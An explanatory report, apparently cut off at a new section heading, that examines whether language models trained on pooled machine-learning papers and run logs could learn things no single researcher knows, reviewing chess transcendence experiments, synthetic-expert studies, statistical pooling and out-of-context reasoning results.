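# Whether models trained on machine-learning research data can learn what no individual researcher knows

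## The claim, and what would show it to be true

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, called its corpus. Machine learning, the field that builds these programs, produces large amounts of text and numbers: papers, the code behind them, and automatic records of experiments, many of which only the person who ran the experiment ever opens. No researcher reads more than a small fraction of this. A model can train on a large part of what is public, and a company can also train one on its private records. The claim is that a model might therefore learn things about machine learning that none of the people who did the research know.

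To make the claim testable, this report says a model knows something if it reliably gets the right answer on cases it has not seen before. The model does not have to be able to explain the answer, since experienced researchers often can't explain theirs either.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The best-known statement of this claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he founded an investment firm. His June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, relies on a lot of speculation and projection, as Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. One chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), describes future AI systems that do the whole job of a machine-learning researcher. They will have read every paper in the field and thought through every experiment ever run at their laboratory, and each copy will learn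 from what the others do. He expects this to give them "far deeper intuitions about ML than any human".

Much of Aschenbrenner's wider argument depends on this claim. He thinks that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress into a year, and the obvious objection is that a million extra researchers don't bring any extra computers to run experiments on. Part of his answer is that good intuition reduces the number of experiments needed. He tells of an intern at a leading laboratory who kept proposing experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were predictable. He reasons that if years of tinkering can teach a person that much, a model should get further, because its developers could train it directly to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. He guesses that better intuition, fewer bugs and more careful planning would together get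 at least ten times as much out of the same computing power. The chapter reports no experiment in which anyone tried such training.

He also passes on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury. If more research effort helped so much, the tens of thousands of academics in the field should already contribute more to the leading models than they do. Bradbury thinks they don't because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies, among other things, that academics have no access to the mass of unpublished detail inside the companies. If he is right, outsiders cannot get the most valuable data for the model he imagines.

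Researchers who had data to test the claim on later made narrower versions of it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, suppose that a model can acquire research intuition more efficiently than a person by going through countless papers and perhaps finding patterns too subtle for people to spot. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fitted a model to records of past training runs and expect a later version to take in orders of magnitude more runs than any individual researcher does.

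The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had the opposite intuition. He asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorised nearly the whole of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. An economics blogger took up the question in *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025). He had once joked that the models had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by then he was less sure. A month later Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made much the same complaint in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He argued that models fill the gaps between things people already know, while a breakthrough needs someone to doubt what the textbooks agree on.

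The blunt objection that models produce nothing new has not held up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several results from AI systems, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, several hundred mathematical manuscripts and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. But Wolf had said that he expected elegant proofs soon and would not count them as paradigm shifts. A milder doubt also remains. In a 2026 talk reported by Air Street Press in *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind said that research agents improve on the state of the art by trial and error but then level off, while human researchers keep improving.

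New theorems also don't settle whether anything came out of pooled research data. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) separates models that learn from human judgment from models that learn against the real world, for instance by trying a program and timing it. The first kind can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely past it. He draws its performance as a curve that follows the best human performance on each task. Such a model beats every individual overall, because nobody is best at everything, but it doesn't beat any specialist at the specialist's own task. This is a good default assumption for the rest of this report, and anyone who claims that a model has hidden knowledge has to show a case where the assumption fails.

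Research data falls on both sides of that line, though. A paper is full of human judgment, but it also contains measurements, which come from the world rather than from anyone's opinion. Whether a model can surpass the experts depends largely on how much it learns from the measurements.

### What training does, and what there is to train on

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with random values. Pretraining feeds it text from a general corpus, one fragment at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the training program compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually comes next. The loss measures how badly the model did, and is lower the more probability the model gave to the actual fragment. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next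 fragment.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. The target doesn't have to be text. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to take a description of a training run and output a single number, the loss that the run would reach.

Models learn poorly from small private collections if developers just continue the same training on them. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model may need thousands of examples of a fact to learn it reliably, whereas a laboratory's notes might mention a hard-won lesson once. Developers could instead supply the relevant records with each question, but the model can then use only as many as fit in its context window.

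The records differ a lot in what they contain. Papers present finished comparisons and explain them, after their authors have chosen what to report. Code preserves what people did, including details that the paper omits. A run log records one training run, including the loss it reached and its hyperparameters, the settings chosen beforehand. The logs that Zhang and colleagues used list the model's size and shape, the amount of data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers), the learning rate (how big the adjustments are), the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment) and a dozen or so other entries. Bad runs are useful in such a collection because a model cannot learn from good settings alone how much a poor setting worsens the result. Tuning records are sets of runs in which someone varied the settings to find good ones. Internal notes and messages contain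 the reasons for people's choices, but hardly any of them are public.

### Three things that nobody may know

"No individual knows it" covers three quite different situations, and people who argue about the claim often have different ones in mind.

In the simplest case, the model works as a very good library, bringing together facts that different people know. One engineer might know that a certain layer keeps training stable at high learning rates, while another knows that a new data mixture helps only at high learning rates. If neither knows both facts, a model that learned both could still advise on a project that needs them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on many specialists can outscore each of them just by drawing on the right one for each question. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean outperforming all of one's sources.

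An undrawn conclusion is one that nobody has inferred, though the facts behind it may all be in print and some people may have read them all. For example, one paper establishes that A leads to B, another that B leads to C, and no one has written that A leads to C. Information scientists call this undiscovered public knowledge, and it is the subject of Patel's question about symptoms and cures. Once a model states such a conclusion, a reader can go back to the two papers and check the steps.

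An unnoticed regularity is a pattern across many recorded results, each of which looks unremarkable by itself, and no document states even part of it. Zhang and colleagues give a possible example, an interaction between the choice of optimizer and the best strength of weight decay (a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero). They describe it as "rarely noticed", which implies that someone had already noticed it.

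A clearer example of the form comes from computational physics. *From Experiments to Expertise* (2026) describes AI agents that calculated properties of materials and saved their findings as they went. In 398 working sessions they recorded no generalisation across compounds. A separate session, given a twelve-word prompt asking for patterns, then produced three from 25 saved findings in under three minutes. One, based on 19 compounds, was that a standard approximation overestimates the spacing of atoms in a crystal by more as the atoms get heavier. No single session could have shown this. Physicists have long known that the approximation overestimates the spacing, so the result is hardly a discovery. The agents also read the findings from notes rather than learning them in training. Still, the episode suggests that an agent can have all the results without seeing the pattern in them, and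 that someone may have to ask it to look.

The rest of this report covers all three, but the most ambitious version of the claim depends on unnoticed regularities. The superhuman intuition about experiments that Aschenbrenner describes would have to consist mostly of them.

### Why recorded outcomes could teach more than the authors knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the level of the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two large prime numbers and then the two primes. The author picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is extremely hard. His more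 ordinary examples are news stories and the results sections of scientific papers.

A results section records what the authors found by running an experiment, often one they ran because they couldn't tell what would happen. The model has only the description of the method, from which it must assign probabilities to the outcome, and its loss depends on how good those probabilities are. Suppose a paper describes two methods and then names the winner. A model that can't tell which is better gives each method 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that has learned enough to give one method 80%, and is right four times in five, has an average loss of about 0.50. Training pushes towards the second model, whatever the authors believed beforehand.

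That establishes an incentive, but replies to the essay pointed out that an incentive doesn't guarantee learning. One describes a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. A trained player that wins a third of its games has learned nothing, however hard the game is. Another reply notes that the loss counts all text equally. Perhaps a dozen of a paper's thousands of words reveal the outcome, so most of the training signal comes from things like grammar and terminology. Many papers also state the outcome in the abstract, so the model can copy it when it reaches the results.

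In a reply of 8 April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways a model might predict the outcome of a news story. It might predict the outcome directly, or it might predict, step by step, how a person would reason about the story and get the outcome from that. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from human reasoning. Christiano thought each method had its strengths, and that the direct one benefits from tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He left the balance between them as an empirical question, which seems right.

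Some evidence already suggests that the incentive in pretraining is not enough on its own. Wen and colleagues asked leading models which of two research ideas had worked better, and the models did about as well as chance, although they had presumably been trained on many results sections. After fine-tuning on 6,000 past comparisons, one of those models reached 77% accuracy.

### Two hundred teams and one small effect

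Noise alone can keep anyone from noticing a regularity in the records. Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses because the initial weights and the order of the data are random.

Say that some setting truly lowers the loss by 0.005, and that the noise from run to run has a standard deviation of 0.02. A team does five runs with the setting and five without, and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference, its typical error from chance alone, is

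0.02 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.0126.

The effect is about 0.4 of a standard error. If the noise follows a bell curve, roughly a third of such teams will find that the setting makes things worse. A sensible team concludes that the setting doesn't matter.

If 200 teams do this independently and we pool all their runs, the standard error shrinks by a factor of the square root of 200, about 14, to 0.0009. The effect is still 0.005, but it is now more than five standard errors from zero, far beyond what chance plausibly produces. Each team was right about its own data, but the pooled data shows an effect that none of them knew about.

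A model fitted to those logs does this averaging as a side effect of training, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average outcome for each setting. Critics of AI-made summaries object to this kind of averaging. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues that a model's synthesis is only a central tendency of its corpus that passes for a consensus. That is a real worry when the corpus consists of opinions, because averaging hides the one dissenter who is right, but the mean is what one wants when combining measurements of the same quantity.

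"The same quantity" is a strong condition. If the setting's effect varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.02, helping in some set-ups and hurting in others, the pooled effect drops from more than five standard errors to three. That is weak evidence for a regularity that wasn't specified in advance. Twenty settings form 190 pairs, and if none of those pairs had a real effect, a search through them would still turn up at least one result of that size about 40% of the time.

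The problem is worse if some teams used the setting and other teams didn't, because losses measured on different data aren't comparable. For this reason, Wen and colleagues compare only ideas tested in the same paper, and Zhang and colleagues label each log with its project.

The noise must also be independent. If all 200 teams copied one evaluation script with a bug that makes the setting look 0.005 better, the pooled results would show a highly significant effect even though the setting does nothing. More data would only make the false effect look more certain. Selective reporting, where teams publish only when the setting seems to help, can cause a similar error.

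There also has to be a simple pattern to find. Twenty settings with five possible values each allow about 95 trillion combinations, so any collection of logs covers almost none of them. Cunningham argues that, in general, thinking harder can replace new data only where a problem has a simple underlying structure. He adds that many problems that looked complicated turned out to have one.

### What a convincing case has to get past

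The surest evidence is a correct prediction of something that happened after the training data ended. A model trained on text from 2023 may appear to predict a 2022 result only because that text reported it. Wen and colleagues therefore tested on pairs of ideas in which at least one appeared after June 2024, when their model's training data ended.

A cutoff date alone doesn't keep the answers out. A model that can search the literature during the test may find the result, so the researchers limited the search to papers from before the cutoff. They also had to describe the ideas without their outcomes, because a summary of a winning method can easily reveal that it won. Run logs can leak answers through near-duplicates, since a model can appear to predict one run well if it trained on another with almost the same settings. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by keeping all runs with the same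 optimizer, model size and data size on the same side of the split. The strictest precaution is to use unpublished experiments.

The model should be compared with the best expert, because the claim is that *no* individual knows what it has learned. Beating the average expert is weak evidence. The model should also be compared with a panel. If five experts who vote together do as well as the model, people already had the knowledge between them and it only needed collecting. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the system of Wen and colleagues scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts and 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, taken together.

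In whole pairs, those scores are 29, 22 and 27. The margin over the best experts is two pairs, on a test so short that chance alone moves a score by about seven percentage points either way. The same questions were also used both to pick the best experts and to score them, which can inflate their score. If five people tossed coins to answer nine pairs, the average number per topic here, the best of them would be expected to score about 69%. A fair test would pick the best experts on one set of questions and compare them with the model on another, and both sets would have to be much longer than this one.

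Last, a model can score well by learning a trivial shortcut. Newer methods usually beat older ones in published comparisons, so a model that had learned only to pick the newer idea would do quite well, but researchers would learn nothing new from it. To look for such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues split their test by whether the newer idea had won, and again by whether the idea with the longer description had won. They also attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up, though it slightly favoured longer ideas. The equivalent check for run logs is to fit a short formula or an ordinary statistical model to the same records and see how far the trained model outscores it.

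## Chess games and simulated experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a small model on chess games between players with ratings of at most 1000, and it ended up playing at about 1500. A chess rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and a gap of 500 points means that the stronger player should take roughly 95% of the points. The model's only training task was to predict the next character in the written record of a game, so nothing rewarded it for winning. How an agent that merely mimics an expert can outperform that expert is a common point of confusion, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). The chess paper gave the effect its name and a partial explanation. (Its first author, Edwin Zhang, also worked on *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. The Zhang who studied training logs is someone else.)

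### The chess experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its users' games. The dataset contained about a billion games played from January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The training data represented each game as a line of standard chess notation and did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

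To measure the models' strength, the researchers rated three levels of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, in games against bots on Lichess. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. The two successes also depended on temperature, a setting applied after training. A trained model gives every possible continuation a probability, and a separate step picks one. At temperature 1, that step draws at random using the model's exact probabilities. At a temperature T below 1, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the likely options. As T approaches zero, this becomes greedy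 choice, which always takes the most likely option. The chess models beat their sources only at low temperatures, and the best results came at 0.001, which is effectively greedy choice.

### Why plain imitation isn't enough

The paper defines transcendence in terms of reward, a score for each answer to each question. Let f₁ to f_k be the experts who produced the training data, f̂ the model, and R(f) the average reward that f earns on a test. Transcendence means

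R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum runs over all k experts.

Now suppose the model imitates perfectly, and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. Its probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. Reward averages in the same way, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max R(fᵢ).

An average can't exceed its largest member, so a perfect imitator at temperature 1 never transcends, however much data it has.

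Low temperature breaks this limit because greedy choice works as a majority vote. For example, in a given position, one player might find the correct move 40% of the time and otherwise fall for a trap on the left of the board, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise falls for a trap on the right. Averaging the two gives the correct move 40% and each trap 30%, so greedy choice always picks the correct move, even though each player usually misses it.

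The vote can also work with a single expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform an expert who usually plays the best move but sometimes plays a random one, because the best move is still the most likely. The model plays the move the expert usually plays, which wouldn't count as a discovery.

The vote helped most in a few positions. The researchers took every position in which the model capped at 1000 had to move during 100 games against the weakest Stockfish level. For each position, they sampled 100 of the model's moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, while others in the same position would have blundered differently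 or not at all.

The authors think the model capped at 1500 failed because its players were too alike. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the data with the higher cap. These were mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every middlegame position is unique.

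A simpler explanation may be that a network of this size that is never given the board position doesn't play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from. That would fit the fact that the two successful models ended at about the same strength although their caps were 300 points apart. A model with a cap of 2000 would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the paper doesn't report one.

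Zhang and colleagues also tested their idea outside chess. In a toy problem, five experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. In a second test, existing language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperature. This provides little evidence about transcendence, because it compares the models with themselves at other temperatures and not with the people they learned from.

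### Other evidence from chess, and the clock

Chess programmers had already seen the effect in Maia, a program designed to play like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine versions of Maia, each trained on 12 million games from one band of ratings. Maia's makers noticed that every version played above its band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the version trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of such players whose individual mistakes average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this version had a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess.

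Some of Maia's surplus may also come from how its training data was filtered. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) point out in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* that Maia's developers removed every position after a player first dropped below 30 seconds on the clock. Maia therefore learned from moves that players had time to think about, while the players' ratings also reflect the moves they made in a hurry.

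To measure how much the clock matters, Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models on human games and gave only one of them the players' remaining time. When players had more than half their time left, their average move was 0.60 pawns worse than Stockfish's best. With less than 5% left, it was 1.36 pawns worse. The model without the clock played worse than the humans when they had plenty of time and better than them when they had almost none. In serious time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%.

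Time pressure can't explain the main result of the 2024 experiment, though. That model faced no time pressure at any temperature, yet at temperature 1 it didn't surpass its cap. The new figures support the proof that plain imitation isn't enough, because when Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves at temperature 1, their better-informed model reproduced the human blunder rate almost exactly.

For people who want a program to play like a human, transcendence is a defect. *Otter* (2026), which presents another human-like chess program, reports that the program predicts too few blunders and describes this as a limitation of all earlier models of human chess. It attributes the problem partly to blunders being rare, so that they count for little in training, and partly to the fact that a model which names the most common move will always miss unusual ones. The second reason seems more important, given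 how well the model with the clock did. As an indication of the size of the effect, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature of a chess network that plays without looking ahead raised its rating by 361 points, with no further training.

### Denoising and the shared mistake

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* studied the question using facts instead of chess. The researchers took the structure of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. The resulting dataset had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 types, such as where someone died or who governs a place. The researchers then simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and got others wrong, had the experts write paragraphs about the entities, and trained a model on the paragraphs. Because the researchers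 had invented the experts, they knew exactly what each expert knew.

The authors call the mechanism from the chess experiment skill denoising. Everyone writes about everything, and everyone makes different mistakes. An example with made-up numbers shows why it is so powerful. Suppose that 20% of experts give the right answer to a question and the other 80% spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer gets 2%. At temperature 1 the model is right 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it squares each share and rescales them, which gives

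0.2² / (0.2² + 40 × 0.02²) = 0.04 / 0.056 ≈ 71%.

Greedy choice is nearly always right. It could go wrong only if a small sample of experts happened to favour a wrong answer.

Suppose instead that 30% of the experts share one misconception and another 50% are spread over the other 39 wrong answers. The same 20% of experts are still right, but greedy choice now always picks the misconception.

| Temperature | Right answers if errors are spread out | Right answers if 30% share one error |
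|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 16% |
| Greedy choice | nearly 100% | 0% |

In the second case, a moderately low temperature helps a little because it removes the scattered errors. A very low temperature does serious harm because the model then repeats the misconception every time, more consistently than any group of people would.

The experiment tested only the favourable case, in which each expert's errors were drawn independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The greedy result is much better than any single expert's, but counting the experts' votes would produce it too. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising gives no evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't.

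### Selection depends on who writes about what

Non-experts often share misconceptions, so *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proposes a mechanism that doesn't need independent errors. In skill selection, the model draws on the right specialist for each question. This works if lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about codes.

Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each expert scores 50%. A model trained on their text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% in both fields, even at temperature 1 and without any vote. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed every expert was equally likely to have answered each question.

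The paper's Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for the model to beat both of two experts. Put simply, the expert who writes more about a question should tend to be the one who is better at it. For each test question, the theorem multiplies how much better the first expert is than the second by how much more likely the first is to have written about it. The average of these products over the test must be above zero.

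The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is right about everything and writes 90% of the text, and another is wrong about everything and writes the rest, the product is 1 × 0.8 on every question, which is positive. But the model is right only 90% of the time, so it does worse than the first expert. This can happen because the proof adds the requirements for beating each expert, and a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative.

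The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different accuracy on each topic. A number α controlled how strongly experts favored topics they knew well. An expert with accuracy s on a topic wrote down each of its facts with probability αs + (1 − α). With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts overall. Its accuracy increased as α approached 1.

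A small calculation shows how sensitive this is to α. Ten people write about a topic. One has 90% of its facts right and the other nine have 1% right. About 82% of the statements they write are true when α is 1, because the nine hardly write anything, but only about 30% are true when α is 0.8. If the nine all believe the same false things, greedy choice is mostly right in the first case and wrong in the second. The experiment covered values of α from 0.8 to 1, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a real field.

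### Generalization, where no expert has the answer

The last experiment used questions that no single expert could answer, unlike the selection experiment, where some expert always knew the answer. Each expert knew one topic, without errors, and each question joined two facts from different topics. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, so neither could say what award the film's writer received. The authors call success on these questions skill generalization.

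The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, trained on six million paragraphs of single facts. It also trained on up to 80,000 joined facts whose two halves belonged to the same expert, to learn what joined questions look like. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, but scored 34% on joined questions whose halves belonged to different experts.

That figure needs a baseline, since a model can get some answers right by guessing. Always giving the most common answer to the second half of the question, such as the award that turns up most often, scores 20%. The model therefore beat this baseline by 14 percentage points, but it still failed to combine the two halves of the answer about two-thirds of the time, even though it had both halves in nearly every case.

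Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the joined facts made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, a simple chain of thought, raised it to over 60%. According to the paper, doing so changes the task from generalization to selection, because once the model has written the name of the film's writer, the rest is an ordinary question that one expert could answer.

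The paper argues that a model should learn to join facts, rather than memorise each joined fact separately, because training favours simple solutions. Memorising 80,000 joined facts takes a table of 80,000 entries. Joining facts on demand takes a table of the single facts, with at most 54,500 entries, plus some fixed overhead for the joining. Joining should therefore win once there are enough examples. By that count there were already enough, unless the overhead was equivalent to more than 25,000 entries, yet the model got only a third of the answers right. Either the overhead is very high for this kind of model or the preference for simplicity is weaker than the argument requires. Accuracy did rise steadily with more examples, but these are limited to the pairs of facts that single experts know. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would help only a little.

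The authors acknowledge that their set-up is artificial and ask for tests in more realistic settings. All the facts are synthetic, the experts write from templates, and the models are tiny by current standards (the denoising and selection experiments used GPT-2, from 2019). They also say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. Every answer in their tests was either something an expert knew or a combination of two things that experts knew.

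### Four meanings of superhuman

A year before the chess paper, Cunningham (2023) worked out much of this with a simple mathematical model in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He lists five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates. Three of them, which he calls noise, specialization and interpolation, match denoising, selection and generalization. The other two are priors, where the model extrapolates differently from people, and tacit knowledge, where people can judge things they can't explain or produce.

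His essay separates four standards that "superhuman" can refer to:

- The model's error is lower than the average person's.
- It is lower than the error of everyone's averaged answer.
- It is lower than the error of the best single person.
- It is lower than the error of whichever person is best on each particular question.

Transcendence is the third standard, but a model that knows what no individual researcher knows would have to meet the fourth. According to Cunningham, noise and specialization can be enough to meet the first three standards, but the fourth requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he had not found a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. The nearest case he could think of was translating between two languages when no living person speaks both, and he knew of no confirmation that a model had done it.

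His example of interpolation fits research data well. Put into terms of training runs, with invented figures, it goes like this. Two laboratories each start from the same recipe, which reaches a loss of 2.50. One switches off a certain setting and gets 2.56. The other leaves that setting on, switches off a different one and gets 2.54. Neither knows what happens with both settings off. A model with both records can work it out:

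2.56 + 2.54 − 2.50 = 2.60.

The answer is exact if the effects of the two settings are additive, as Cunningham assumes in his model. If they interact, no model or person can learn the answer from these three runs.

The model does well in the example because the laboratories wrote down only what they had observed. By the same mathematics, if people record only some of their observations, the model does worse than they do on everything they left out. If they also write down their guesses about everything else, the model can't distinguish the guesses from the observations. Cunningham conjectures that, with two such people, the model would learn roughly the average of their beliefs, and so do worse than each of them on the questions that person had studied.

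A model has to learn tacit knowledge from people's ratings instead of their writing. He cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written summaries 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been trying to satisfy the same criteria. The equivalent in research would be a model trained on which ideas senior researchers like. It could search through far more ideas than they could, but it would only find ones they already had the taste to approve.

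### Which of these could research data support?

Denoising works for measurements if their errors are independent, as in the calculation with 200 teams, but it's a poor way to learn from researchers' choices, because many researchers start from someone else's code and leave most of its settings alone. If a thousand projects inherit a learning rate from one popular repository, a model that learns what people usually do counts one person's decision a thousand times. The other values that a few researchers tested get little probability, and sampling at low temperature removes them completely, which is the same problem as with the 30% misconception. Run logs can help because they record what each setting led to, so a model can learn to predict the result instead of the choice.

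Selection looks more promising because researchers mostly write about their own specialities, but it can fail for popular methods. Machine-learning papers also compare a new method with its rivals, and the researchers running the comparison have less experience with those rivals and less reason to tune them well. A popular method may appear in far more papers by other people than in papers by those who understand it best. In that case, most of the writing about how well the method can work doesn't come from the people who know most about it, and the condition in Theorem 2.1 fails.

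Generalization is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, and research data has the right structure for it because related facts that depend on one another are scattered across thousands of papers. In the two-expert test, the model succeeded only a third of the time when it answered without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that a model should work through the steps in writing. Real papers also rarely state facts in uniform sentences like those in the test, and some of their claims are false.

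None of the three mechanisms covers a regularity that nobody has noticed. The nearest thing is what Cunningham calls priors, for which he had only a hypothetical example. A model trained on old records of the sky might pick up a cycle in the movement of Venus that no astronomer of the time had seen. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would answer as those astronomers would have, because that is how people answered such questions. If it were given the start of an observation record for that date and had to fill in the position, its answer might follow the cycle. A model trained on research data might behave the same way. It would repeat the consensus when asked which optimizer is best, but its prediction for the last line of an unfinished run log could reflect a regularity that researchers had missed.

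## Facts scattered over separate documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like Cunningham's hypothetical one about Venus. They fine-tuned language models on thousands of individual observations of something hidden, then asked the models directly what it was. The models could often name it, although no training document did.

A model can join scattered facts during training, so that the conclusion is already in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or it can store the facts separately and join them only when it writes out its reasoning about a question. The intuition that Aschenbrenner describes would have to come from training. Experiments suggest that training is fairly good at combining many observations of one thing, but bad at linking one fact to another.

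### A city known only by its distances

In one task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes, such as City 50337, and wrote short questions about each city's distance or direction from known cities. One answer was that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. That places it somewhere on a huge circle, and it takes several circles to find the exact spot. To keep the task from being too easy, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added random errors of up to 200 km. Each code had about 5,000 training examples.

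They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on these examples. Without writing out any reasoning, the models correctly named the city a code stood for 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had learned to identify the local dish from a list of five foods. Although the wrong options came from nearby countries, the models put 57% of their probability on the right one, compared with 20% for guessing at random.

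In a second task, 19 simple arithmetic rules had random six-letter names. A typical training example gave one input and one output for a rule, such as 19 and 6 for the rule "divide by three and round down". The fine-tuned model could write most of the simpler rules as a line of code. In a separate run it learned additions as unusual as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have just remembered from pretraining.

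The researchers also tested coin tosses, which are the closest of their tasks to pooled run logs because each example is mostly noise. The models had to tell a coin that lands on its favoured side 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The standard deviation of a single toss is about 0.46 for one coin and 0.40 for the other. For a 10% risk of error either way, the number of tosses n must satisfy

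1.28 × (0.46 + 0.40) / √n ≈ 0.10,

which gives an n of about 121. Treutlein and colleagues put the minimum at 122. When asked for the bias, all the models leaned towards 80%, including those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin leaned that way more strongly, and from the exact probabilities the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Training had put the information into the models, but someone who just asked for the most likely answer wouldn't have found it.

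For comparison, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned. It did no better than the baseline on cities and coins, and it beat the baseline on arithmetic by less than the fine-tuned models did. With examples in its prompt, the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on cities, but still worse than fine-tuning.

This is a real advantage for training, but the comparison was uneven. The fine-tuned models saw thousands of examples of each hidden thing, although increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. The prompted model also wasn't allowed to write out any reasoning. A model that could work through the geometry in writing might do much better, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

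Fine-tuning failed in several ways too. The model struggled with rules that both multiply and add, and it beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned rule after another. In a version where the rules had no names and the model had to work out which two of five had produced its data, it did better than chance but still badly. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. They blame a bias from pretraining towards famous places, so they used five famous cities in the main experiment.

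A model trained on run logs could likewise credit an effect to the best-known cause when the measurements support an obscure one. The successes were also limited to hidden things that the model already had words for, and each usually came with its own label. There may be no words or label for a regularity that no researcher has noticed.

### Facts that work in one direction

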